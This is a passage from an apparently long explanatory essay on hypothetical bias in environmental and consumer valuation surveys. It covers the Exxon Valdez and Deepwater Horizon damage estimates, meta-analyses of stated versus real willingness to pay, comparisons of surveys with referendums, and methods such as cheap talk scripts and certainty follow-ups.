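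Some of the panel's concerns were testable. In 1993 Carson and colleagues repeated the Alaska survey with a new sample and got an average of $52.81, compared with $52.80 in 1991. In one version, respondents put a paper ballot in a sealed box so that the interviewer could not see their vote. This made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people had voted for the plan to please the interviewer. Neither result rules out the possibility that the stated amounts were too high.

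The panel acknowledged that nobody could check passive use values directly against behaviour, and suggested testing similar surveys against real referendums and donations. It cited a study of two Montana rivers in which one group said what they would give to keep water flowing for rare fish and another was asked for a real donation. More people agreed to give when the gift was hypothetical, but the average gift among those who agreed was much the same. This suggests that a survey might overstate the number of supporters more than how much each would give.

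Arrow and colleagues wrote in the panel's report that no "automatic or mechanical calibration" seemed possible, and left judges and juries to decide how far to trust each survey. Economists sometimes credit the panel with the rule that stated values should be divided by two, but the report contains no such rule.

The rule is usually traced to a regulation that NOAA proposed on 7 January 1994. The proposal would have required officials claiming damages to calibrate their survey results. By the usual account, they would have had to halve the values unless they had evidence for a different adjustment. *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1994), in which the Department of the Interior asked whether it should adopt similar standards, describes other parts of the proposal. These include a response rate of at least 70 percent and a scope test, with three versions of the damage where feasible.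 To keep the test from being too easy, the proposal treated two versions as too far apart if more than 95 percent of people in a trial saw a meaningful difference in value between them.

Halving the figure from a survey like Alaska's would have lowered an estimate that already reflected cautious choices. A fixed divisor also assumes that the bias is constant, but for the Sandhill deer permits it varied from one auction to the next. NOAA issued a new proposal in August 1995. Copple (1995), in *NOAA's Latest Attempt at Natural Resource Damages Regulation*, complained that it avoided the choice of valuation techniques and the question of how far polluters should pay for passive use. The final rule followed in January 1996, and the instruction to halve seems never to have taken legal effect.

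### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico released an estimated 134 million gallons of oil, about twelve times as much as the Exxon Valdez. NOAA and the other public trustees commissioned a new national survey. In NOAA's *The True Cost of an Oil Spill*, an agency economist explains that people who never go to the Gulf may still care about the damage there, so the loss could extend to anyone in the country.

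Between October 2013 and July 2014, interviewers questioned 3,656 adults, 48 percent of those they sought. They described a programme that would prevent a similar spill in the next 15 years and asked each person to vote for or against it at one of five one-time tax amounts, assigned at random. Half of the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The rest also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table gives the share voting for the programme.

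| Tax | Smaller set of injuries | Larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The answers passed both consistency tests the researchers had set. Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level it was higher for the programme that prevented more harm. The cautious estimate of the mean was $136 per household for the smaller set of injuries and $153 for the larger. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gave the total of $17.2 billion that the researchers published in 2017.

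This total is not directly comparable with Alaska's $2.8 billion, which was based on the median. For the larger set of injuries, the median lies between $15 and $65, so using it would have given less than $7.4 billion. The mean is much higher because 28 percent of respondents voted for the programme even at $435, the highest tax in the survey. Counted at $435 each, they contribute about $122 of the $153 mean, but the survey could not show how many of them would have paid the tax.

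BP had already settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, including $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources. The reasoning behind the settlement is confidential, so the survey's influence on it is unknown.

The consistency tests are evidence against the claim that people ignore what they are buying, but they cannot detect a uniform overstatement. If every household's stated value were twice what it would really pay, support would still fall as the tax rose and be higher for the larger set of injuries. The answers would pass both tests even though the $17.2 billion would be twice the true figure, and only a vote followed by a real tax bill could reveal the error.

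## Purchases in experiments: how large the gap is across studies

Ronald Cummings, Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström compared real and hypothetical purchases of electric juicers, chocolates and calculators in *Homegrown Values and Hypothetical Surveys* (1995). Participants saw a price and answered yes or no. Those offered juicers included members of a church group. A real offer of this kind is incentive compatible, like the goose hunters' cheques. More people said yes when the purchase was hypothetical than when they had to pay.

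Two years later, *Hypothetical versus real willingness to pay* (Johannesson, Liljas and O'Conor, 1997) found almost no gap. The researchers randomly divided participants into two groups and asked one group an open-ended question about the most they would pay for a box of chocolates. The other group bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. As in the fourth deer-permit auction, bidders had no reason to bid less than the item was worth to them. The averages were 89.50 Swedish kronor for the hypothetical question and 87.40 for the auction, a calibration factor of 1.02. But the hypothetical answers varied almost twice as much, with a standard deviation of 75 kronor against 39.

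The result did not hold up when Johannesson (1997) repeated the experiment in *Some further experimental results on hypothetical versus real willingness to pay*. The average was 133.33 kronor for hypothetical willingness to pay and 81.62 for real, a factor of 1.63. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, which for a gap this wide implies very small groups, perhaps 12 to 15 people each if they were equal in size. The real average was 6 kronor lower than in the first experiment, and the hypothetical average was 44 kronor higher.

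Both chocolate experiments also compared an open question with an auction, so the groups differed in more than whether payment was real. *Hypothetical versus real payments in Vickrey auctions* (Blumenschein, Johannesson and colleagues, 1997) removed that difference by using a second-price (Vickrey) auction for both real and hypothetical payments. Hypothetical bids were again higher than real ones.

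### Why the averages range from 1.2 to 3.2

A single small experiment can evidently give almost any estimate of the gap, so economists have turned to meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3. Murphy and colleagues reworked that evidence in 2005 under stricter rules. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed more than 500 articles and used 131 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) collected 159 comparisons from 14 countries, with half of the comparisons from the United States. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed 462 ratios for the Montreal research centre CIRANO. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt,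 2020) left out public goods.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Ratios | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 | 908 | almost 2 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues, plain average | 50 papers | 84 | 3.2 | – |
| Kanya and colleagues, pooled | 50 papers | 54 | 1.79 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
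| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | – |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers took the average. Suppose ten experiments give these ratios of hypothetical to real value:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0, 3.5, 12

The median is 1.35 and the mean is 2.6, the same as Murphy and colleagues found. The last experiment accounts for 12 of the total of 26. Without it, the mean drops to 1.56, while the median hardly changes. The real data are skewed in the same way. The 83 ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected range from 0.76 to 25.08, and 70 percent of them are below 2. The ten largest average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54.

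Averaging ratios also gives overstatement more weight than understatement. Overstating a value fourfold and understating it fourfold are equally large errors, but their ratios, 4 and 0.25, average 2.1, which looks like strong overstatement. Researchers can treat the two directions alike by averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting the result back, which gives 1.76 for the ten invented experiments.

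This partly explains why Kanya and colleagues report two figures. Their 3.2 is the plain average of every comparison that reported mean values for both hypothetical and real choices. For the 1.79, they averaged logarithms and gave more weight to more precise results. Only 54 comparisons had enough statistical detail for this, so the lower figure also reflects the exclusion of the other 30.

The median ratio of stated to real value, about 1.4, shows how far off a typical experiment is. The mean better reflects the rare experiments with very large gaps. Neither is quite right for adding up stated values across many goods, because expensive goods count for more in a total. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, the average stated value was $26.55 and the average real value was $11.69, a ratio of 2.3.

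None of these figures applies to every survey. Kanya and colleagues estimated that sampling error could explain only about 3 percent of the variation among their 54 ratios. The rest reflected differences between the goods, participants and methods.

The figure of 1.21 may be too low. Schmidt and Bijmolt write that they used natural logarithms, in which case their average of 0.1889 converts to an overstatement of 21 percent. But they print the logarithms of two extreme ratios, 8.1 and 9.1, as 0.9079 and 0.9582, which are base-10 values. The natural logarithms would be about 2.1 and 2.2. If the whole data set was in base 10, the average overstatement would be about 54 percent, much closer to what the others found. Their other results would still point in the same direction, but the percentages would be too small.

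### What counts as a comparison

Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies with both hypothetical and real values and kept 28. They included only studies that used the same method to ask for both values, which the two chocolate experiments did not do. They left out studies of sellers, because there were too few, and 13 yes-or-no studies that reported only the share of people who said yes.

Murphy and colleagues were strict because of a problem in List and Gallet's analysis, which found that sellers overstated more than buyers. That analysis had only eight ratios for sellers. Two came from a single study that compared an open question with an auction, and they were at least 17 times the average of the other six. When Murphy and colleagues tested how much the result depended on those two ratios, the difference between sellers and buyers no longer held.

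Kanya and colleagues were more permissive about which comparisons they included. In 39 of their 159 comparisons, the hypothetical and real questions had different formats, and sometimes the original researchers had set the real price using the hypothetical answers. Those researchers also disagreed about how close the two values had to be, so some called a survey valid while others called one with a similar ratio invalid. A 1987 study of strawberries concluded that survey answers agreed with real purchases, but Harrison and Rutström later argued that the same data showed an average overstatement of 58 percent.

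The average gap also depends on whether it includes surveys that tried to reduce the bias. Atozou and colleagues included 171 ratios from such surveys, which averaged 1.42, and 291 from other surveys, which averaged 2.52. Their overall factor of about two therefore depends on how many surveys of each kind researchers happened to run.

It is harder to decide what to do with extreme results. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped their two largest ratios, but their main findings were similar with those ratios included. Murphy and colleagues ran their analysis both with and without their five largest, and warned against dismissing these as outliers. They found no pattern that explained when such large ratios occur, so a researcher cannot rule out getting one in the next survey.

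Journals may also prefer studies that find a large gap, which would make the published averages too high. Researchers check for this with a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. If small studies with small gaps have gone unpublished, one side of the plot has too few points. Schmidt and Bijmolt's plot was symmetric, and 22 of their original 117 ratios came from unpublished work. Kanya and colleagues' plots suggested missing studies, but they cautioned that their large and small studies also used different methods.

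The averages may also understate the gap. Hu points out in Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* that most of the "real" purchases took place in experiments, where being watched may make people spend more freely than they would in a shop.

Newer work has not replaced these estimates. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) pooled surveys that ask a single yes-or-no question, but it studied how reliable the survey estimates are rather than how they compare with real payments.

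### Larger amounts

Murphy and colleagues concluded that the stated amount was the best predictor of the gap. They reported that stated and actual payments were about equal when people said they would pay $10, which implies that surveys about cheap products need no correction. The ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.5 when people said they would pay $21.50 and 2 when they said $32.50.

Their published equation is less reassuring:

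ln(real value) = 0.199 + 0.498 × ln(stated value) + 0.046 × ln(stated value)²

The equation predicts a real value of $4.90 for a stated $10, a factor of 2.0. Murphy and colleagues use it to calculate factors of 1.84 at $7.18 and 2.59 at $26.55. Both sets of figures rise with the stated amount, but only one set implies that small stated amounts are accurate.

Some of the rise comes from how the factor is calculated. It is the stated amount divided by the amount paid, so if a group happens to give high hypothetical answers, both its stated amount and its factor go up. In the second chocolate experiment, the stated average and the factor were both higher than in the first, though people paid about the same for chocolates in both. A plot of these two results would show the factor growing with the stated amount, even though only the hypothetical answers had changed much.

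Schmidt and Bijmolt measured a product's value by what people actually paid, which biases the result in the opposite direction, because an unusually high real average lowers the ratio. They still found that the factor rose by roughly 2 percent for each extra $100 of product value, though this just missed significance at the 5 percent level. If the effect is real, a plausible reason is that budgets limit real payments but not hypothetical ones, which matters much more for a camera than for a bar of chocolate.

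The kind of product had a clearer effect. The factor was about 18 percent higher for specialty goods, which buyers go to unusual trouble to find, than for everyday convenience goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest this is because people find it harder to judge what specialty goods are worth to them. But they found no extra bias for innovations, whose worth should also be hard to judge.

### Public and private goods

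Several meta-analyses, including those by List and Gallet and by Penn and Hu, found more hypothetical bias for public goods, such as protecting a forest, than for private goods, such as a juicer. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the simple average was 4.9 for purely public goods and 2.5 for purely private ones. But a 2017 meta-analysis by Foster and Burrows found more bias for private goods, and Murphy and colleagues' result depended on which other variables they included. Atozou and colleagues found almost identical medians, 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

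A few extreme studies of donations may explain much of the higher average for public goods, since a few such results will raise a mean without shifting a median. In one study, on protecting rainforest, women said they would give $27.97 on average and gave $3.23, while men said $72.22 and gave $6.14. The stated amounts were 8.7 times the actual amounts for women and 11.8 times for men.

Experiments that vary the good while holding the method constant are better evidence of how the type of good affects the bias than comparisons across studies. Haghani and colleagues describe one by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter, who found significant bias in contributions to a wildlife campaign but none for a voucher. They attributed the difference to the campaign's moral appeal, because a hypothetical gift lets people think well of themselves without spending money. If they are right, the bias depends more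 on whether paying for a good seems virtuous than on whether the good is public.

The way researchers ask may also affect the gap differently for the two kinds of good. Atozou, Bergeron and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving meta-analyses on hypothetical bias by using separate models* that meta-analyses should stop combining the two kinds.

### Direct and indirect questions

Researchers can ask people directly what they would pay for a product, or they can use an indirect method, such as a choice experiment, and calculate willingness to pay from people's choices among products. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated willingness to pay by more than direct questions did. Marketing textbooks predict the opposite and recommend indirect methods because they resemble shopping. For convenience goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model put the overstatement at 9 percent with direct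 questions and 19 percent with indirect methods. For specialty goods, the figures were 28 and 40 percent.

Murphy and colleagues had found less bias with choice-based questions, but they counted simple yes-or-no questions as choices, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt counted them as direct questions. The two papers could both be right if yes-or-no questions produce less bias than open ones and a long series of product choices produces more than either. Schmidt and Bijmolt's result still conflicts with that of Penn and Hu, who found less bias in choice experiments specifically. Penn and Hu also found that auctions, despite their reputation, reduced the bias little compared with a referendum vote.

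An indirect method could go wrong because of how researchers calculate willingness to pay from choices. Suppose a model fitted to a participant's choices gives a coffee grinder 6 points, subtracts half a point for each dollar of its price, and gives the option "none of these" 1 point. The grinder scores higher than "none" at any price below $10, so her willingness to pay is $10. Now suppose she picks "none" less often because no money is at stake, and the model gives it −1 point instead. Her calculated willingness to pay rises to $14, although the value of the grinder and of a dollar have not changed. This fits the earlier finding that people in choice experiments overstate how likely they are to buy at all, but are often about right on what they would pay for a better version.

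Schmidt and Bijmolt offer a different explanation, which is that people who make many choices in a row try to be consistent with their first one, even though it may have been close to arbitrary. Their later answers then look like stable preferences but are based on a poor first choice.

### Students, and the same people asked twice

Much of the evidence comes from students, and nobody has shown convincingly that they exaggerate more or less than other adults. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, but every student study in their sample was a laboratory experiment, so they could not separate the effect of using students from the effect of the laboratory. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a factor 11 percent lower in student samples. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the plain averages for students and non-students were nearly the same, at about 3.0.

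Studies also disagree on whether asking the same people both the hypothetical and the real question narrows the gap. Murphy and colleagues suggested that it does, because people want to stay consistent. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a factor about 9 percent higher when the same people answered both questions, though this effect dropped out of their simpler model. They suggest that two similar questions under different conditions may draw attention to the contrast. Atozou and colleagues also found less bias when separate groups answered the two questions, particularly for private goods.

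The most direct evidence favours the consistency explanation. Haghani and colleagues report that Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter ran equivalent experiments with separate groups and with the same people questioned twice, and found a larger gap between the separate groups. In a meta-analysis, by contrast, studies that question the same people twice may also differ in their goods, prices and the time between the two questions.

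How well people understand the real task may matter too. Schmidt and Bijmolt found a factor about 20 percent higher in studies that let participants practise in mock auctions before the real one. They don't explain this, but newcomers to an auction may bid more than the product is worth to them until they see how it works. If so, some of the smallest gaps came from inflated real bids rather than accurate hypothetical answers.

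## Surveys checked against binding votes, and methods that reduce the gap

Most of the experiments behind these averages compared a real purchase with an answer that could not affect anything. A government survey is different if officials may act on the results. Richard Carson, who led the Alaska survey, and the economist Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that respondents who know this do best by answering truthfully, if the question takes the right form. An early version of the argument, developed with Mark Machina, appears in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000). In a later commentary, *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* (2010), Carson and Groves rejected hypothetical bias as an ill-defined idea.

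Their theory turns on consequentiality, a respondent's belief that her answer may affect what the government provides and what she must pay.

### Why a vote should get a truthful answer

Suppose a project is worth $30 to a resident, and a survey asks whether she would vote for it at a tax of $20. The project would leave her $10 better off, so if a yes from her raises the chance of it going ahead by one in 10,000, answering yes rather than no is worth a tenth of a cent to her. At a tax of $40, the project would leave her $10 worse off and a yes would cost her a tenth of a cent, so she does best to answer truthfully in both cases.

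This result holds for any chance above zero. If the chance is zero, every answer leaves her equally well off, so economic theory predicts nothing about what she will say.

The result requires four conditions: the respondent must care about the outcome, the government must be able to make her pay, the survey must ask for a yes or no on a single project, and more yes answers must make the project more likely. Under these conditions, an advisory survey of a sample of residents gives each respondent the same incentive as a binding referendum.

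Compulsory payment matters most. Suppose that a charity, not the government, wants to fund the project and asks the same resident whether she would donate $40. The project is worth only $30 to her, but she should say yes, because a yes makes a fundraising campaign more likely and commits her to nothing. When the campaign begins, she may give $5 and hope that others give enough. Her answer overstated her value by a third, but comparing it with her gift would suggest an eightfold overstatement, because she gave only a sixth of what the project is worth to her. Carson and Groves therefore object to using donations as the benchmark, and their objection applies to the rainforest appeal, where stated gifts were about ten times the real ones.

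People can have reason to answer a survey truthfully even when any payment comes later. For example, a legislature might use a survey to decide whether to hold a referendum on a compulsory tax. Someone who wants the project at that price should say yes in both the survey and the referendum, and someone who doesn't should say no in both, because a yes in the survey could lead to a tax she cannot avoid.

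As with donations, people asked about a new product have an incentive to overstate their interest. A shopper who might want a new coffee grinder has reason to tell the manufacturer that she would buy it, because her answer may help bring it to the shops and she can decide later. Carson, Groves and Machina call a new private good one of the worst cases for a yes-or-no question. Economists had often treated familiar private goods as the easiest test of survey valuation, reasoning that a method that failed for juicers would surely fail for wilderness. When a product is already on sale, customers have an incentive to understate their interest, because seeming reluctant may get them a lower price. Carson cites surveys that underpredicted the use of existing toll roads.

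A question with more than two possible answers also loses the guarantee. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that no such format can make answering truthfully the best choice for everyone, unless one restricts what people may prefer. Suppose a respondent likes plan C best, then the status quo, then plan B. If she thinks C has no chance, she should choose the status quo to help stop B, and a researcher would then conclude that she does not value C. Choice experiments usually offer at least three options, so they are open to this problem.

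The theory predicts the direction in which an incentive will push answers, but not how strongly. The pleasure of supporting a good cause could easily outweigh a tenth of a cent. People also seem to answer less strategically than the theory predicts. In Bohm's television experiment, incentives to misstate made little difference, although he had appealed to participants' honesty. More than half of the Thai parents said no to the dental plan, even though saying yes would have cost them nothing. Carson himself writes that the puzzle about donation surveys is why the gap is not larger.

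### Surveys compared with referendums

The theory predicts that a survey about a compulsory tax should match a real vote on it. Johnston (2006) tested this in *Is hypothetical bias universal?*, using a water supply project in Rhode Island. Residents first answered a survey about the project at several prices, as part of the actual policy process. A binding referendum followed at one of those prices, $250. At that price, 48 percent supported the project in the survey, compared with 46 percent in the referendum.

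Carson and Groves call this the cleanest recent comparison and report that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). But that p-value implies a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the data would also fit a moderate overstatement. A match at $250 also doesn't show whether the survey was accurate at other prices, as it would need to be to estimate average willingness to pay.

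In November 2010 the town of Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property tax surcharge to pay for open space, recreation and water protection. The measure's supporters had kept quiet about it to avoid stirring up opposition, so Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, were able to survey people who mostly did not know a vote was coming. They sent 1,250 questionnaires before any press coverage and 750 after some had appeared, and used the answers of people who went on to vote. Only 6 percent of the earlier group knew about the referendum.

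The questionnaire also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they thought officials would take the survey into account. Vossler and Watson counted those who answered 1 ("not taken into account") as believing the survey was inconsequential. The figures in the table come from their presentation of the study, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*. The last column is the average gap between survey and referendum across the town's six precincts.

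| Group | People | Yes | Average precinct gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% | – |
| All survey respondents | 478 | 50.7% | 6.0 points |
| Thought the survey might count | 370 | 57.4% | 3.9 points |
| Thought it would not count | 91 | 25.6% | 29.6 points |

The survey as a whole slightly understated support. The gap was 9 to 11 points in three precincts, and these differences were significant or nearly so. Among people who thought the survey might count, support did not differ significantly from the referendum result in any precinct. As the theory predicts, people who gave the survey a small chance of mattering answered much like those who were sure it would matter, and only those who gave it no chance answered differently.

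For the town as a whole, though, dropping the sceptics made the survey less accurate, moving its estimate from 3 points below the result to 4 points above. Either error could be chance. The larger problem is that Vossler and Watson did not assign people their beliefs. Residents who distrust the town government may expect it to ignore surveys and may also oppose giving it more money. If so, most of them would also have voted no in the real vote, and removing them would make support look higher than it was, much as removing hunters who refused large offers lowered the selling price of a goose permit.

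The data can do little to settle this, as a rough calculation shows. If the sample mirrored the voters, and those who thought the survey might count voted as they had answered, about 38 percent of the sceptics must have voted yes to produce the town's total. That is more than the 26 percent of sceptics who said yes in the survey, but well below the share among everyone else. Sampling error alone, though, would allow any figure from below 20 percent to almost 60 percent.

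How researchers count undecided respondents can matter as much. Vossler, Kerkvliet and colleagues (2003), in *Externally validating contingent valuation*, compared a survey with a referendum on open space in Corvallis, Oregon. The shares in favour matched closely only when the researchers counted "undecided" as no. The Alaska survey used the same rule for people who were not sure. The rule is sensible, but an analyst who chooses it after seeing the election result has adjusted the survey to fit the result.

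Carson also cites a broader comparison of 616 pairs of estimates from 83 studies. Survey values for goods such as fishing sites averaged 0.89 times the values inferred from behaviour, including travel and house purchases. This is evidence against a general rule that surveys overstate values. But the behavioural estimates also depend on assumptions, such as the value of travel time in the goose study. Carson notes that published ratios cluster either near one or at very high values, which suggests that researchers' expectations affect which results are published.

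### Predicting what sways voters

A survey can get the level of support wrong and still identify what changes it. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on individual foreigners' applications for citizenship. Voters received official descriptions of the applicants, so researchers could estimate how characteristics such as country of origin changed the share of votes against an applicant. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) surveyed people from the same population, showing them descriptions of invented applicants with the same characteristics.

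Researchers compared several survey formats with real votes on applicants. A vignette describes an applicant in a short text, while a conjoint design lists the applicant's characteristics in a table. The most accurate format was a conjoint design that showed two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates of each characteristic's effect came within 2 percentage points of the effect in the real votes.

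This result is encouraging because respondents could have hidden a prejudice that voters had shown in the secret ballot. When respondents compare two applicants who differ in many ways, they may find it easier to reject one because of his nationality without making that reason obvious. However, the test concerned treatment effects, not the overall level of support for applicants.

People sometimes misreport votes they have already cast. Funk (2013), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared the results of 184 Swiss federal votes with telephone surveys conducted in the two to three weeks after each vote. Although respondents had nothing to predict and could no longer influence the decision, the share who said they had voted yes differed from the official result by an average of 4.7 percentage points. In about half of the votes, the difference was too large to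 attribute to chance. The largest gap was in a vote on better conditions for working mothers, where 72 percent of respondents said they had voted yes and the official result was 55 percent.

Funk found that the surveys leaned towards the left-wing party's position and towards whichever side had won. One explanation is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Another is that people with unfashionable views refuse to be interviewed. To distinguish between these explanations, Funk compared votes held on the same day, about which the same people had been surveyed. The leftward lean appeared only in votes that the public considered important, which suggests that some respondents misreported how they had voted.

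Final polls on banning same-sex marriage in the United States put support for the bans about three points too low, which looks like another gap between what people say and how they vote. But an analysis published by the Haas Jr. Fund, a foundation, found no evidence that respondents were reluctant to voice opposition to gay marriage or confused a yes vote with a no vote.

Gaps of a few points in Rhode Island and Middleborough are therefore no larger than those that arise when people report a past vote. But a survey can forecast a vote accurately and still overstate what people would spend on their own, because people vote for some things that they don't buy. A single ballot is almost as unlikely as a survey answer to decide the outcome, and a voter pays only if everyone else does too.

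### Votes in the laboratory

Laboratory referendums gave a less favourable result. In these experiments, one group votes on whether each member must pay a fixed sum towards a public good, and everyone pays if a majority says yes. Another group votes on the same proposal but pays nothing. Cummings, Elliott and colleagues (1997) made this comparison in *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* and concluded that the hypothetical vote was not incentive compatible, meaning that the voting format alone did not secure truthful answers.

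Timothy Haab and colleagues replied that the two groups might have valued the good equally, and that the hypothetical answers might just have been noisier. For example, if people's answers reflect values that average $8 with a standard deviation of $2, about 16 percent will vote to pay $10. If careless answers raise the standard deviation to $10, about 42 percent will, although the average is still $8. A vote at a single price cannot distinguish a wider spread from a higher average. *Should We Trust Hypothetical Referenda?* found the statistical method behind this reply faulty and sided with the original conclusion.

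The direction of the gap also varies from place to place. For *Is Hypothetical Bias a Universal Phenomenon?*, Ehmke, Lusk and List held real and hypothetical votes in China, France, Indiana, Kansas and Niger. The bias differed significantly between locations, and participants in Niger understated what they would pay.

Carson and Groves object to all such experiments on the grounds that participants knew the hypothetical vote would change nothing. The theory therefore makes no prediction about that vote, and they call the comparison "completely useless" for judging surveys that might affect a decision. This objection is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever a survey overstates support, a defender can say afterwards that it was inconsequential. A fair test has to establish in advance the chance that answers will have an effect. Vossler and Watson list several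 experiments in which participants' answers had some chance of affecting the outcome, and say these typically found no bias among people who believed their answers would have consequences.

The wider literature partly fits the theory. Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, analysed 220 comparisons and found a statistically significant gap in about 60 percent of them. Referendums on public goods were about 31 percentage points less likely to show a gap than yes-or-no questions about private goods. Yes-or-no questions about public goods outside a referendum, nearly all of them about voluntary donations, were no less likely to show one than those about private goods. Carson and Groves would expect both results.

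But open-ended questions about public goods did about as well as referendums, even though they give respondents no comparable reason to be truthful. The measure is also crude, because a study with few participants may fail to find a significant gap even when the gap is large.

### What the corrections do

When researchers cannot make a question consequential, they try to correct the answers. A cheap talk script, shown before the questions, tells respondents about hypothetical bias and asks them to avoid it. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor introduced the best-known version in 1999. Their script explained that more people vote yes in a hypothetical referendum than in a real one, and asked participants to vote as if they would really have to pay. In their experiments, this eliminated the gap.

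Later results have been mixed, and it is hard to say why, because the scripts vary so much. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, reviewed 172 articles and found that scripts differed widely in length, wording, structure and effectiveness. Most of the articles did not make the script available, so other researchers often cannot repeat the test or tell which sentences had an effect.

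Carson and Groves doubt that anyone understands how the scripts work. If a respondent already does best by telling the truth, hearing about other people's errors should not change her answer. If it does, she may have inferred something unintended, such as that the product disappointed earlier buyers, or that other people will avoid paying and the project will fall through. Carson and Groves object less to milder scripts that only ask people to check what they can afford, since these may make careless respondents think. Even so, a script that discusses costs but not benefits lowers people's stated willingness to pay.

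*Information Videos Mitigate Hypothetical Bias in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Lin, Nayga and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with beef jerky in which students at a Chinese university made 16 choices between products. One group had to buy what they had chosen in one randomly selected task. Four other groups chose hypothetically after receiving the same cheap talk script and product information, some as text and some as video. All four still showed hypothetical bias. Video brought most of the values closer to those of the group that had to buy, and viewers understood hypothetical bias better. The bias was larger for a low-carbon label, which mainly benefits other people, than for a plant-based label, and video reduced it less. Since every hypothetical group received the script, the experiment did not measure how large the bias would have been without it.

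In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks everyone who said yes how sure they are, often on a ten-point scale, and counts the less certain ones as no. In the analysis by Little and colleagues, this lowered the probability of a significant gap by about 68 percentage points, compared with about 44 points for cheap talk.

The weakness of this method is that the forecast depends on which cut-off the researcher chooses. If 60 of 100 people say they would buy a coffee grinder, 48 of them might rate their certainty at 7 or more, 40 at 8 or more, and 29 at 9 or more. If 40 people really buy it, a cut-off of 8 gives the right forecast. But a researcher who doesn't know the real figure has no reason to choose 8 over 7 or 9, so she could forecast 48, 40 or 29 buyers. A cut-off that worked for coffee grinders may also be wrong for other goods, such as wetland protection.

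Some surveys ask respondents to commit to answering honestly before they see the questions, either by taking an oath or by signing a statement. Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues had people swear on their honour before bidding in an auction. When the bids were for a dolphin protection scheme, the oath reduced the highest bids but also turned some zero bids into positive ones. Changes in both directions are better evidence of honesty than a fall in the average bid. But an oath can only correct answers that people know to be untrue, so it doesn't help when someone sincerely expects to buy a product and later changes her mind.

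Consequence scripts tell respondents that officials will see the results and may act on them. Unlike the other methods, they try to create the incentive that Carson and Groves's theory requires. They depend on respondents believing them, and in Middleborough about a fifth thought that officials would ignore the survey. The scripts also have to be true, so a researcher who will only publish the results in a journal cannot honestly promise that a council will use them. In one study that Carson and Groves cite, a consequence script and a cheap talk script produced the same average values, both lower than those from a plainly hypothetical question. The two scripts may have corrected the same error, or each may simply have made people more cautious.

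### More accurate answers, or only lower ones

A correction can make the survey average match the real one without making individual answers more accurate overall. In the grinder example from the start, 60 people said yes and 40 bought; 25 said yes but didn't buy, and 5 said no but bought. Suppose a correction changes 20 of the yes answers to no, so that the totals agree and the calibration factor is 1. If all 20 come from people who didn't buy, the number of wrong answers falls from 30 to 10. If the 20 are chosen at random from the yes answers, about 12 will come from people who bought, and the number of wrong answers rises to about 34.

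Only a within-person test can tell these outcomes apart, and many tests include no real choice for comparison. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues collected 56 articles that tested corrections in choice experiments. They distinguish tests of absolute effectiveness, which include a realistic benchmark, from tests of relative effectiveness, which only compare hypothetical answers with and without the correction. A relative test can show that a script lowered willingness to pay, but not that the lower figure was closer to the truth. Researchers have also begun to test many methods against each other, as in *The Efficacy of Seven Hypothetical Bias Mitigation Methods* (2025), but ranking methods by how far they lower the answers would have the same flaw.

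Haghani and colleagues conclude that the corrections are effective overall, despite some variation, and recommend that every choice experiment use at least one. This advice is reasonable for a new consumer product, where overstatement is likely, but risky as a universal rule because most of these methods shift answers in one direction. Certainty recoding, for example, can only remove yes answers. It would have widened the gap in Niger and in the full Middleborough sample, where people had already understated their support.

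Certainty follow-ups still seem the best way to identify which answers are wrong, since a hesitant yes is a plausible sign of someone who won't pay. Cheap talk doesn't help identify individual wrong answers. For a survey that may influence a compulsory tax, the evidence from referendums favours making the consequences clear without trying to correct the answers. In Rhode Island, a script that cut support from 48 to 40 percent would have tripled the error, even though it would have looked like a successful correction.

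## Risk, generosity and harm: laboratory choices with and without real stakes

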